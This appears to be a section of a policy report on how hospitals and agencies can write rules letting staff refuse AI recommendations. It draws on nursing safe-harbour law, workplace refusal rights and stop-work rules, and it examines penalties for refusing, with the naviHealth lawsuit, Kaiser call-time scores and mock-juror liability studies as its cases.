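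## Writing the rule: who may refuse, on what grounds, and what happens next

Once a hospital has decided which outputs staff may override freely and which need a second opinion, it has to write the rule in words a nurse can use during a night shift. It can borrow from existing rules. Texas has had a procedure since 1999 for nurses who object to an instruction. American labour law lets workers refuse some dangerous tasks, and offshore energy companies must let anyone on site stop unsafe work. The people who wrote these rules had to settle most of the same questions, though they weren't thinking of AI.

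### Safe harbour in Texas

A safe harbour is a procedure that protects people from penalty if they follow its steps in good faith. Texas nurses have one under section 303.005 of the state's Occupations Code, *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025). A nurse who believes her employer is asking her to breach her duty to a patient can ask a nursing peer review committee whether she is right. Employers with few nurses do not need a committee, so their nurses may have nobody to ask.

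The Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020) explains that a nurse must invoke safe harbour before she carries out the instruction. She gives her supervisor a short written notice or, if a patient needs her immediately, makes the request aloud and the supervisor writes it down. She completes a detailed account before she goes home, and the committee considers the case later.

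While she waits, the nurse may follow the instruction she objected to, unless it is criminal or unprofessional or she lacks the skill to do it safely. The board cannot discipline her for following it. Safe harbour therefore works best for a nurse who complies under protest. Melissa Beebe could have used it to protect her licence and record her doubts about the sepsis alert, but her leukaemia patient would still have had the blood test.

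A Texas nurse who refuses relies mainly on section 301.352, *Protection for Refusal to Engage in Certain Conduct*. It lets her refuse to do something that would break the state's nursing rules or give grounds for reporting her to the board, provided she states this reason when she refuses. Adam Hart told the charge nurse that the fluids could end up in his patient's lungs. That was a good clinical reason, but in Texas it might not have counted as the legal reason the section requires.

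The section also does little to protect a nurse who is reasonable but mistaken. If the committee decides that the instruction would not have broken the rules, she loses her protection from discipline for refusing. She is still protected for having asked the committee in good faith, but that is not much use if the employer says it dismissed her for the refusal. The medical staff or the medical director decides whether a physician's order was medically reasonable, and under the code their decision on that point is final. A dispute over a sepsis protocol that a physician had ordered would probably go to them.

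Texas has some good smaller rules. Employers must tell nurses about safe harbour, cannot remove it by contract, and cannot punish a colleague for telling a nurse that it exists. However, the record of a spoken request is valid only if both the nurse and the supervisor sign it, so a supervisor could defeat the request by not signing. Under the board's *Safe Harbor Quick Request Form* (2017), a written request remains valid even if the supervisor refuses to sign.

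It is hard to tell how well any of this works. The board tells employers, in its *BON Safe Harbor Resources for Facilities*, to keep the form that documents a review and not to send it in, so these forms do not provide a statewide count of requests or a record of what happened to the nurses who made them.

### Refusing dangerous work

In 1974, a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio fell to his death through a wire-mesh screen that hung about 20 feet above the floor. Twelve days later, a foreman told two of the dead man's colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, to work on an old section of the screen. Both had already complained to two managers and contacted the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They refused to do the work, and the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their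 files.

The Secretary of Labor sued on their behalf, relying on a regulation that protects some refusals. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* lists five conditions for a protected refusal. The worker must reasonably fear death or serious injury, refuse in good faith, and have no safe alternative. There must be too little time for an inspection, unless one has already taken place. The worker must also have asked the employer to fix the danger, if possible.

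A worker who meets these conditions is protected even if he is wrong about the danger, because the test in the regulation, which FindLaw reprints, is what a reasonable person would have concluded in the same circumstances. This is more generous than the Texas rule on refusals. But the Supreme Court pointed out that the worker risks dismissal if a court later finds that he acted unreasonably or in bad faith. He also cannot order the employer to repair the hazard or make his colleagues leave. The regulation does not require employers to pay people for work they refuse, and the Court left open whether Deemer and Cornwell should get their six hours' wages.

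Few workers who file retaliation complaints get an official finding in their favour. In the 2023 fiscal year, OSHA decided 2,688 such complaints under the workplace safety law. It found merit in 12, and another 675 were settled, so about a quarter of the workers got some positive outcome. The agency dismissed 1,550 complaints, and workers withdrew the other 451. These figures cover every kind of retaliation, including punishment for reporting a hazard, so they do not show how people who refused work fared. Some of the dismissed complaints were no doubt weak. Still, a nurse would be unwise to refuse an order on the assumption that an agency will later rule in her favour.

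### Stopping the job for everyone

Offshore operators have to go further than Whirlpool did. *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to give all personnel stop-work authority. Anyone can stop a job or decline a task that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Everyone told to stop must do so at once, while the person in charge makes sure the work stops safely. Work resumes when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger is over, and someone must record that decision in writing.

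People who have such authority often do not use it. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* describes a 2010 survey of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, who said they stepped in on only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they noticed. *Study* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011) reports that they often held back because they did not believe they could intervene effectively. The consultancy behind the survey also found that 97% of workers felt they had authority to stop work, according to NASP's *60% of safety risks go unreported*. This evidence is weak because the consultancy has an interest in the problem and the answers rely on memory, but the gap between having the authority and using it is large. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions another survey, in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work.

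*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) is more encouraging. It draws on three months of observation in a water company, including shifts with six repair crews. The crews stopped jobs often, usually by handing them to another crew with the right equipment or skills. They found this easy because they saw it as doing the job properly rather than making a safety decision. Written procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but rarely made them stop, since the next crew would face the same procedure.

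This was one department of one company, and repairing a leaking pipe is usually less urgent than treating a patient. But it suggests that a right to refuse is more useful when staff have another way to do the work. Weber, MacGregor, Provan and Rae also concluded that stopping work depends on more than an individual's willingness, and that formal authority needs a supportive workplace. A hospital that adopts a refusal rule should therefore put at least as much effort into making sure somebody answers the nurse's call as it puts into the rule itself.

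### When refusing is dangerous too

Deemer and Cornwell refused to protect themselves. Hart was protecting his patient, so the dangerous-work regulation would not have covered him. Some American laws cover refusals made to protect other people. According to OSHA, a truck driver may refuse to drive if he reasonably fears that the vehicle's condition will seriously injure him or the public. But a clinician's refusal can be more dangerous than a driver's, because a patient with untreated sepsis may die, while a truck left in the depot rarely hurts anybody.

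Doing nothing is therefore a poor default in a hospital. A factory rule can often leave the machine switched off, but a clinical rule has to state what care continues after a refusal. It also needs a stronger check on the person refusing, because the patient suffers most if a nurse misjudges a sepsis alert. A worker who fears falling through a screen already has a strong reason to judge the danger carefully, since he will suffer if he is wrong.

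Ontario deals with this conflict by limiting the right to refuse. Employers there may not discipline workers for refusing unsafe work, as PSHSA's *Right to Refuse* (2026) explains. But the Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* lists hospital staff, police officers and firefighters among those with a narrower right. Some workers cannot refuse if refusing would directly endanger another person's life, health or safety, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met*. The authorities investigate such refusals as complaints instead.

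Nurses still have some protection under this limit. During the SARS outbreak, an Ontario nurse refused to care for an infected patient because her employer had not fitted her with the required respirator. The province's labour ministry upheld her refusal, according to *My Right to Refuse Unsafe Work* from ONA, the provincial nurses' union. The union considers the danger of infection part of the job, but not the danger of working without proper equipment.

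A hospital's rule on AI should compare the danger of refusing a recommendation with the danger of following it, rather than copy Ontario's limit. Refusing a sepsis alert nearly always poses some danger to the patient, but following it may too. A ban on any refusal that might endanger someone would have required Hart to give the fluids.

### Which staff and which outputs

A deployer could limit the power to refuse to licensed professionals, extend it to everyone who gives direct care, or copy the offshore rule and include all personnel. Licensed staff have the training to judge most clinical outputs, and their licensing boards also provide a check on careless refusals. But a care assistant may be the first to notice that a patient cannot swallow the tablets a system has recommended. Texas did not extend its refusal protection to physician assistants until 2017, in a separate section of the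 Occupations Code, which shows how a list of professions can leave people out for years.

It makes sense to give the power to refuse to anyone whose job includes assessing the patient or case, within the limits of that job. Everyone else should be able to ask for a pause while someone with that power reviews the recommendation. Agency staff and trainees need the same power as permanent employees, because they face the same recommendations and are easier to get rid of.

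The next choice is whether to name particular systems or describe what they do. A list is easy for staff to check but goes out of date whenever the hospital buys something new. The U.S. Senate bill avoids this by covering software that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. According to the text on GovBuddy, AB 2575 had similar wording but excluded tasks such as booking appointments and processing payments where these do not require a professional licence. A deployer could use the broad description in the rule and list examples in an appendix, stating that a system does not have to be listed to be covered.

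The rule must also cover orders based on an AI output, such as the one Hart refused. Staffing software needs separate rules, because a nurse cannot sensibly decline a shift pattern at the bedside. The Texas procedure at least covers assignments as well as clinical acts, so a nurse there could challenge an unsafe patient load even if an algorithm had set it.

### Overriding, or opting out as well

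The Senate bill protects only overrides, so each protected refusal is tied to a particular patient and a reason a colleague can check. Opting out is harder to justify for a system that monitors patients for danger, because a nurse who switches off sepsis alerts for a whole shift cannot have a clinical reason for rejecting an alert she never sees.

The case for opting out is stronger for tools that mainly save work. If a patient does not want software to listen to her consultation, the doctor should be able to write the note himself. This takes him longer but does not reduce the patient's protection. A rule could therefore allow staff to opt out of drafting and transcription tools for any patient, but require a manager's agreement before they turn off monitoring. The experience of the water crews suggests that the hospital must also keep the older method available, since a doctor who can enter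 notes only through the AI tool has no real choice about using it.

### Honest belief, reasonable judgment or proof

The strictest test would require the professional to prove that the output was wrong, but almost nobody could meet it at the bedside. Hart could not have proved what the fluids would do to his patient without giving them. Proof is a suitable test for deciding afterwards whether to correct the software.

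At the other extreme, a rule could protect anyone who honestly believed she should refuse. Such a rule is simple and gives staff confidence, but it also protects a nurse who sincerely thinks all algorithms are useless and rejects their alerts without ever looking at her patients. The Senate bill's test is fairly close to this rule.

A standard of reasonable judgment is the best compromise. The rule should protect a professional if a competent colleague could have made the same decision from the same facts, even if most colleagues would have decided differently. The comparison must use what she knew or should have checked at the time, and consider the harm that wrongly refusing or wrongly accepting the recommendation would do.

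Many existing rules use the term "good faith" for something closer to a reasonableness test. Texas requires a reasonable factual or legal basis, and the stop-work directive of NIST, a US government measurement institute, treats good faith as something a reasonable person would agree with. Leaving "good faith" undefined invites an argument about whether sincerity is enough.

A hospital's rule is safer if it says nurses "may" decline unsafe outputs rather than "must," since their professional code already gives them that duty. If the rule said "must," a nurse who missed an error would have broken it. The NIST directive says that staff "shall" stop work in imminent danger, and the offshore rule gives workers both the power and the responsibility to stop work. Havinga and colleagues note that such policies can let an employer blame workers after an accident.

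### How quickly, and with how much explanation

A nurse cannot tell from the Senate bill's phrase "in a timely manner" whether she has five minutes or an hour, although a court could apply it. Fixed limits are clearer, but one limit cannot suit both a sepsis alert and a benefits decision. The deployer should set a limit for each type of urgent output and apply it to whoever reviews the refusal. A professional who needs another two minutes to examine the patient should have them unless the delay is dangerous.

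If a system places an order automatically after ten minutes without a response, a refusal also has to stop the countdown. Otherwise the treatment may arrive while the nurse is still waiting for a physician.

Requiring no explanation would keep refusal quick, but nobody could learn from the refusal or tell whether it was careful or careless. A full report at the time would take the nurse away from the patient and push her towards accepting the recommendation. Texas separates the quick notice from the detailed account, which is a sensible compromise. For AI outputs, one sentence should usually be enough, such as "kidney failure, cannot take this much fluid". The deployer could ask for a longer account by the end of the shift if a reviewer disagreed or the patient came to harm.

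Professionals should give their reason for refusing in ordinary professional language. Texas nurses who refuse have to state that the instruction would violate the rules or be reportable, and a rule like that favors people who remember the required wording.

### Who takes over, and what care continues

The easiest solution is to give the task to another staff member. This worked for the water company because the second crew often had something the first lacked. In a hospital, it works if the nurse declines because she is unfamiliar with a piece of equipment, but not if the treatment itself is dangerous to the patient.

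A disputed step should therefore go to somebody with the authority to change the plan, who must examine the patient or the original records before deciding. If this reviewer disagrees with the refusal, she should carry out the step herself or find someone willing to do it. The professional who refused can then stand by her judgment, and it is clear who is responsible for overruling her.

The hardest question is what happens if no reviewer comes. The rule could make staff follow the output after a set time. That would protect patients against missed infections, but it would remove the power to refuse just when the hospital was short of doctors, and it would give managers little reason to provide a reviewer. Letting the refusal stand would give managers a strong reason to provide one, but the patient would bear the risk if they didn't. Letting it stand seems better if the professional has examined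 the patient, because she is then the only person who has. It is acceptable only if other care continues and someone keeps checking whether she was wrong.

The offshore rule also supports this, since it requires even an emergency stop to be orderly. For each urgent output, the deployer should name interim steps that are useful whether the output is right or wrong. The times below are examples.

| Output | Does it need a second opinion? | What continues after a refusal | Who reviews it, and how soon |
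|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Yes | Vital signs every 15 minutes; staff prepare the treatment | Duty physician, within 10 minutes |
| High risk score on a child protection call | Yes | The call stays open; the worker contacts the school or family doctor | Supervisor, within 4 hours |
| Recommendation to discharge early | No | The patient stays and current care continues | Nobody |
| Draft clinical note | No | The clinician corrects the draft or writes a new note | Nobody |

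### Who may suspend the tool

Offshore, the most junior worker can halt a job and everyone must comply. A hospital could let any nurse switch off an alert system in the same way. That would limit the damage from a sudden fault, but it would also magnify one nurse's mistake. Reserving the decision for a committee avoids this, but a committee that meets every three months can't respond quickly when a faulty update starts giving every patient the same score.

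A middle course is to let any member of staff request a suspension and give one manager on every shift the authority and access rights to carry it out. The manager could suspend the tool on a single ward if only that ward has the problem. The hospital must also decide how staff will work without the tool, for instance by returning to a paper checklist for sepsis. As in the offshore rule, a named person should decide when to switch the tool back on and record why.

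### A model clause

The following clause combines these choices. List A names the roles with the power to refuse, and List B is a table like the one above. Opting out and suspending a tool would need separate clauses.

> Staff on List A who have assessed a person may decline an AI output, or an instruction based on one, if they reasonably judge from the facts known to them that following it would be worse for that person. They must say at once what they are declining and why, withhold only the disputed step, and continue other care and the interim steps on List B. If List B requires a second opinion, they must also call the duty reviewer, who must examine the person or the original records within the stated time. If nobody comes, the refusal stands and the interim steps continue. A reviewer who disagrees must take over the step or assign it to someone willing. No protocol or other policy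 may remove this power, and the employer may not penalise anyone for using it as described here, even if the refusal proves wrong.

### Three invented cases

A sepsis alert appears for a 70-year-old man with heart failure. The protocol calls for blood tests, antibiotics and two litres of fluid. His nurse listens to his chest, hears crackling and sees that his ankles are swollen. She tells the charge nurse that she will not give the fluids because his lungs already seem to be filling up. She draws the blood and starts the antibiotics, which she does not dispute. She also calls the duty physician, who arrives eight minutes later and orders a much smaller amount of fluid.

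The clause works well here because it lets the nurse divide the protocol into steps. The charge nurse cannot pass the fluids to a colleague, since only the reviewer can reassign a disputed step. The clause would not have protected the nurse if she had refused the whole protocol from the corridor on the grounds that the alerts are "usually wrong", because she would not have assessed the patient.

In the second case, a child protection hotline receives a call from a landlord, and the tool gives the family a score of 19 out of 20. The caseworker opens the original records and sees six earlier reports, all from the same landlord during a rent dispute. Investigators found nothing each time. She declines to send an investigator, keeps the call open and telephones the child's school. Her supervisor reads the file three hours later and notices that the school nurse once recorded an unexplained bruise.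 He disagrees and sends another caseworker to the home.

The caseworker keeps her protection because her reason was relevant and he could check it. However, "the person concerned" in the clause could mean the child or the parents, and a visit that protects one may distress the others. A child welfare agency should specify that it means the child. It should also decide what happens when a caseworker rejects a low score and wants to investigate. The clause allows this, but a needless investigation can harm a family too, so the agency might want a second opinion whether a caseworker rejects a high score or a low one.

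The third refusal turns out to be wrong. A woman recovering from hip surgery has a fast pulse, and the system flags her for sepsis. Her blood pressure and temperature are normal, and her last dose of painkiller has worn off. Her records show that the antibiotic in the protocol damaged her kidneys two years ago. The nurse decides that pain is probably causing the fast pulse, withholds the antibiotic and calls the duty physician, who is busy with a cardiac arrest. At the second 15-minute check, the patient's blood pressure has fallen. The nurse calls the emergency team, which starts a different antibiotic. The patient did have sepsis and spends a week in intensive care.

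The nurse is protected if a competent colleague could have made the same judgment before the blood pressure fell. She would lose that protection if she had guessed at the blood pressure or skipped the later checks. The delay still harmed the patient, and no wording of the rule could have made the refusal harmless. But the interim steps limited the delay to half an hour, and the hospital learned that it needs a second reviewer at night. The disciplinary questions are who should judge whether she was reasonable and what the hospital may do if she was not.

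### Drafts that fail

Small changes in wording can ruin a rule like this. Suppose the hospital wrote that a nurse "may override an alert with the approval of the attending physician". That might work on a weekday morning, but at night the physician may be at home or in the operating theatre, leaving the nurse in the position that Beebe described. The hospital could fix this by requiring a call instead of an approval, naming a substitute, and stating what happens if neither person answers. Similarly, the dangerous-work regulation expects workers to ask the employer for a correction only "where possible".

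Another hospital might add that "nothing in this policy affects the duty to follow standard operating procedures". The sepsis protocol is a standard operating procedure, so this exception would remove the right to refuse in the very cases the policy was written for. AB 2575 avoids this problem because its own exception does not cover policies that forbid overrides.

Hospitals need some exceptions, and they could adapt a narrower one from federal labour law. *Employee refusal to comply with safety rules*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, generally lets employers discipline workers who refuse to follow appropriate safety rules, and distinguishes this from refusing to do dangerous work. A hospital could likewise state that the right to decline an output does not excuse anyone from washing their hands or checking a patient's identity, because those safety rules apply whatever the software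 recommends.

The last failure is a rule that doesn't say what happens after a refusal. A benefits agency might tell its caseworkers that they "may decline any AI recommendation" and stop there. A caseworker then declines a recommendation to suspend a disabled man's payments. The software has no button for declining, so she leaves a comment. After 48 hours, the system treats the case as unanswered and suspends the payments. One more sentence in the rule, requiring payments to continue until a person decides otherwise, would have protected him, provided someone also changed the software to match.

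## Removing the penalties for refusing

The nurse in the third invented case withheld an antibiotic from a patient who turned out to have sepsis. Under the model clause, her hospital may not penalise her if her judgment was reasonable. But if the hospital bans only formal discipline, she could still face other penalties, and each needs its own remedy. Her monthly score might fall because she acted late on a sepsis alert, or she might have to spend half an hour on a form. The patient could also sue her, whatever the hospital had promised.

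| Penalty | Example | Who can remove it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal discipline | A written warning for declining an alert | The employer | Discipline only if colleagues find the care itself was poor |
| Performance targets | A score that falls when a nurse departs from the software | The employer | Stop scoring agreement with the software |
| Extra work | One click to accept, a form and a phone call to refuse | The employer, with the software's vendor | Make refusing about as quick as accepting |
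| Legal liability | A malpractice suit after a refusal | Legislatures and courts | The employer can pay the costs and keep good records |

### Formal discipline

A hospital first has to decide who judges whether a refusal was reasonable. Ideally, two or three clinicians who do the same job would judge it. The manager who runs the alert system should not, nor should the one whose order the nurse declined, since both have a stake in the answer. The clinicians should read the record only up to the moment of the refusal, because it is hard to judge a decision fairly once you know that it went badly. In the invented case, they would see the patient's readings and records as the nurse saw them, but would not be told about the week in intensive care.

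If the reviewers think a competent nurse could also have refused the alert, the hospital should close the case and keep it out of her personnel file. If she never measured the patient's blood pressure, the hospital could do whatever it normally does when a nurse skips that check, from retraining to dismissal if she keeps doing it. But it should treat her the same as a nurse who skipped the check and followed a wrong alert. If only the nurse who refused gets a warning, the hospital is punishing her for refusing.

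The rule should also cover the weeks before a decision. If a hospital suspends a nurse without pay while it investigates her refusal, she loses money even if the reviewers clear her. She should stay on full pay, and she should keep her normal shifts unless there is evidence that she is a danger to patients.

Formal discipline is the easiest penalty to ban because it leaves a written record. A performance target can discourage refusal just as effectively, even if nobody mentions refusal.

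### The 1% target at naviHealth

The American health insurer UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will need nursing home rehabilitation. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, then review whether the insurer should keep paying.

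In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported on internal documents about these staff. Managers had set them a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to STAT's *UnitedHealth faces class action lawsuit over algorithmic care denials* (2023). Ars Technica noted in its account of the investigation that the target had been 3% in 2022. Former case managers told STAT they could be disciplined or fired, even though the patients they kept in care met Medicare's criteria for staying.

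For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Nobody can forecast an old person's recovery from a stroke that precisely. STAT calls this an overall target in its summary of the series *Denied by AI*, which suggests that the company averaged it over many patients. Averaging would give a coordinator some room, but not much. If she had 20 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, she could exceed the total by four days. If one patient needed an extra week, she would have to make up the other three days by sending somebody else home early.

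UnitedHealth told STAT that the tool was a guide for planning care, not for deciding coverage. According to Futurism, the company also denied that naviHealth "incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". It said that medical directors based the denials on Medicare's criteria, not on a tool or a performance goal. This does not rule out that staff had such a goal.

UnitedHealth Group gave more detail in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). A care coordinator may approve further care but may not deny it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether a patient still qualifies refers the case to a medical director, a physician who decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the predictions to prepare for a patient's discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing the case, though the company says coordinators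 make the final decision on dates.

On this account, coordinators could override the algorithm and keep a patient in care past the predicted date without asking anyone. They needed a doctor only to end coverage. But a coordinator with a 1% target would have good reason to refer patients to a doctor as the predicted date approached, even if she thought they should stay. STAT pointed out that the physicians were reviewing recommendations from staff who were subject to the target. The former staff may therefore be right that they could not safely disagree with the algorithm, even if the company is right that only doctors issued denials.

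Some evidence also suggests that the predictions reached the doctors. STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained records in which a naviHealth medical director cited a prediction of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer qualified for care. The records concern one patient, whose insurer was not UnitedHealthcare, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the doctors ignored the tool.

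### Where the lawsuit stands

Two families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth paid for 19 days of physical therapy in a nursing home and then said he was safe to go home. His family spent about $150,000 on his care over the following year, until he died. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the AI model's projections.

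The plaintiffs also say that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. This figure is the share of appealed denials that patients won, and by the plaintiffs' own account only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, whose outcomes are weak evidence about the other 998. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports a later federal figure, that insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials of nursing-home stays that naviHealth had processed. This figure has a similar weakness, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, a reversal rate that high suggests that many coordinators had good grounds for disagreeing with the prediction.

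In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families continue with claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's policy documents said clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims, so the question is whether the company broke that promise by using AI.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017 (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company had argued that such records were irrelevant and too sensitive. The judge refused to order the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee, but she found the coordinators' records directly relevant because they could show whether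 the company punished people for missing the target and whether its practices changed when it adopted the tool.

The same order cites a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth in 2019. This does not show that the target caused the increase, since the insurer had handed the whole review process to a new company. Blumenthal (2025) recalls in *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC* that the insurers the Senate investigated denied that such technology had the final say.

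No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the families to ask for a class action on behalf of other patients, and a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip. At a hearing on 1 September, the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer, gave the families' experts another month, and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Even if the families win, staff who lost their jobs will get nothing from this case, because it concerns what the insurer promised its customers.

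### Call times and scores at Kaiser

Nurses on Kaiser Permanente's advice lines describe less direct pressure. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), seven current and former nurses say that managers routinely criticise them or call them to a meeting if they spend more than 15 minutes with a patient, and that call time affects their monthly scores. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, once stayed on the line with a suicidal man for over an hour until the police reached him. She knew the call would throw off her average for weeks. A nurse at one Kaiser location told KFF Health News about an unwritten limit of 12 minutes.

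A time limit on calls indirectly makes it harder for nurses to disagree with the software, because a nurse who doubts its advice has to ask more questions, which lengthens the call. Pa Vue, who has represented colleagues in performance meetings, told The Markup that she has seen nurses get lower scores for following their professional opinion over the software's recommendations. She lost points herself for repeating advice to a patient who she feared had a heart problem.

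In the summer of 2024, Kaiser began testing an AI tool that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice, according to the nurses. One said it "would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses signed a petition that asked, among other things, for the right to exercise their professional judgment. The tests ended that November, but union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back.

Kaiser denies that it uses average call time to assess performance or enforces limits on it. It says its call-centre tools support quality assurance and have human oversight. It would not answer questions about the tone-scoring tool. The nurses' union was about to negotiate a contract, with AI likely to be an issue, so its members had a reason to publicise their complaints. Sanchez said she had not seen anyone fired over long calls. As at UC Davis, both accounts may be honest if Kaiser has no official limit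 but local managers keep asking about averages. Kaiser could settle much of the dispute by publishing how it calculates the monthly score.

### Which targets have to go

Managers have good reasons to watch these numbers. Nursing-home care is expensive, and a caller with chest pain may be waiting while another talks for an hour. Banning all targets would therefore go too far.

A target is harmful if a nurse who refuses a wrong recommendation scores lower than one who follows the same recommendation, because the target then penalises good refusals. The naviHealth target, as STAT reported it, clearly does this. Kaiser's scores do too if Vue's account is accurate.

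An employer should not score individuals on how often they agree with the software, or on how closely their patients match its predictions. It could instead look at whether patients needed emergency care soon after a call or a discharge. Team averages are still useful. If calls are getting longer, the manager can find out why or add staff, without any nurse having to make up for an hour spent with a suicidal patient.

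Some employers might keep the target but exclude every case in which a worker overrode the software. This would protect honest refusals, but it would also let a slow worker improve her score by overriding a few harmless recommendations. Colleagues would have to check a sample of the excluded cases, so dropping the individual target may be simpler. The problem probably extends beyond these two companies, since about half the nurses in the Black Book survey said AI-derived data feeds into their reviews or coaching.

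### Extra work at the moment of refusal

A nurse can often accept a recommendation with one click, but to override it she may have to fill in a form, call a physician or find a supervisor. If she refuses six wrong recommendations in a shift and each refusal takes five seconds, she spends half a minute on them. A three-minute form raises that to 18 minutes, a ten-minute call to an hour, and a 20-minute search for a supervisor to two hours. Kaiser's advice nurses told The Markup that they get 30 seconds or less between calls when the lines are busy, so a three-minute form would take up at least six of those breaks.

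Any comparison of the time it takes to accept or refuse a recommendation should include the work that follows the click. Accepting a sepsis alert means drawing blood and starting treatment, so refusing may save time even if it requires a form. Accepting a discharge recommendation or a drafted note usually finishes the job, so requiring a form to refuse is a deterrent. A hospital should time accepting and refusing from start to finish for each kind of output before deciding which needs to be easier.

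Clinicians have objected to such steps. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an earlier study in which ophthalmologists disliked features meant to reduce bias because they added work, for instance by asking the doctors to justify certain decisions. Other systems slow down acceptance by making users commit to a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation. In the research Mastrianni and colleagues review, this can make people less likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it is right, and users find such systems less useful.

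Making refusal quicker is therefore better than making everything slow. The button for declining should be on the same screen as the one for accepting. The software already records the patient, the time and the recommendation, so the nurse should only have to add her one-sentence reason. If the rule requires a second opinion, the same button could page the duty reviewer, who would then have to find the nurse. Hospitals should ask vendors for these features before buying the software, because adding them later may be slow and expensive.

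An extra step before acceptance makes sense for the few recommendations that could do serious harm if wrong. Before a frail patient goes home early, for example, the software could prompt the nurse to confirm that someone has examined the patient that day.

Staff also need time to find the errors. The composite nurse in the report by Wells and Park uses at least eight kinds of AI in one shift, and part of her work is checking chart summaries and orders written by software for mistakes. If a hospital cuts staff because AI drafts the notes, and its nurses have no time to check them, they will accept many notes unread. Staffing plans should include time for checking as well as for refusing.

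### Liability and the standard of care

An employer can remove the first three penalties itself, but not the fourth. In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to prove that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is what a competent colleague would have done, so a treatment that fails or a refusal that turns out to be wrong is not automatically negligent.

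An AI output does not replace this standard, but either side can use it as evidence. If a nurse refuses a sepsis alert and the patient dies, the family's lawyer can say that she ignored a warning. If she follows it and gives fluids that fill the patient's lungs, the lawyer can say that a competent nurse would have noticed the dialysis catheter. As the tools become more common, expert witnesses may testify that competent clinicians consult them.

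*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes a British project in which doctors used simulated AI tools in mock consultations with actors. Both groups agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks", absorbing the blame for choices that developers and hospitals made. The project recorded what people believed, and a court might decide differently. But a doctor who expects blame whether they follow the AI's recommendation or refuse it will probably choose whichever option seems easier to defend.

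### What mock jurors decided

In the United States, juries decide many malpractice cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system advised a doctor and the patient was harmed. The system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

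Doctors who accepted an AI system's advice to give standard care faced less blame than those who rejected it. When the system recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar reduction in blame. This is discouraging for anyone who wants clinicians to refuse odd recommendations, since standard care is normally the legally safe choice.

A follow-up by Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, extended the question to legal systems where court-appointed experts decide liability instead of jurors. It also found that following AI advice can reduce a doctor's liability.

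Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge a radiologist who missed something on a scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the design. One group of 652 people read about a missed brain bleed, and another of 682 read about a missed cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient, as reported in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

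| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants were most likely to blame a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI. The share who did so was about 23 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when the AI had also missed it. But even when the AI had missed it too, at least half of the participants blamed the radiologist, and the difference from using no AI could have been due to chance. So a clinician can be blamed after either agreeing with the AI or refusing its recommendation, though the risk seems greater after a refusal.

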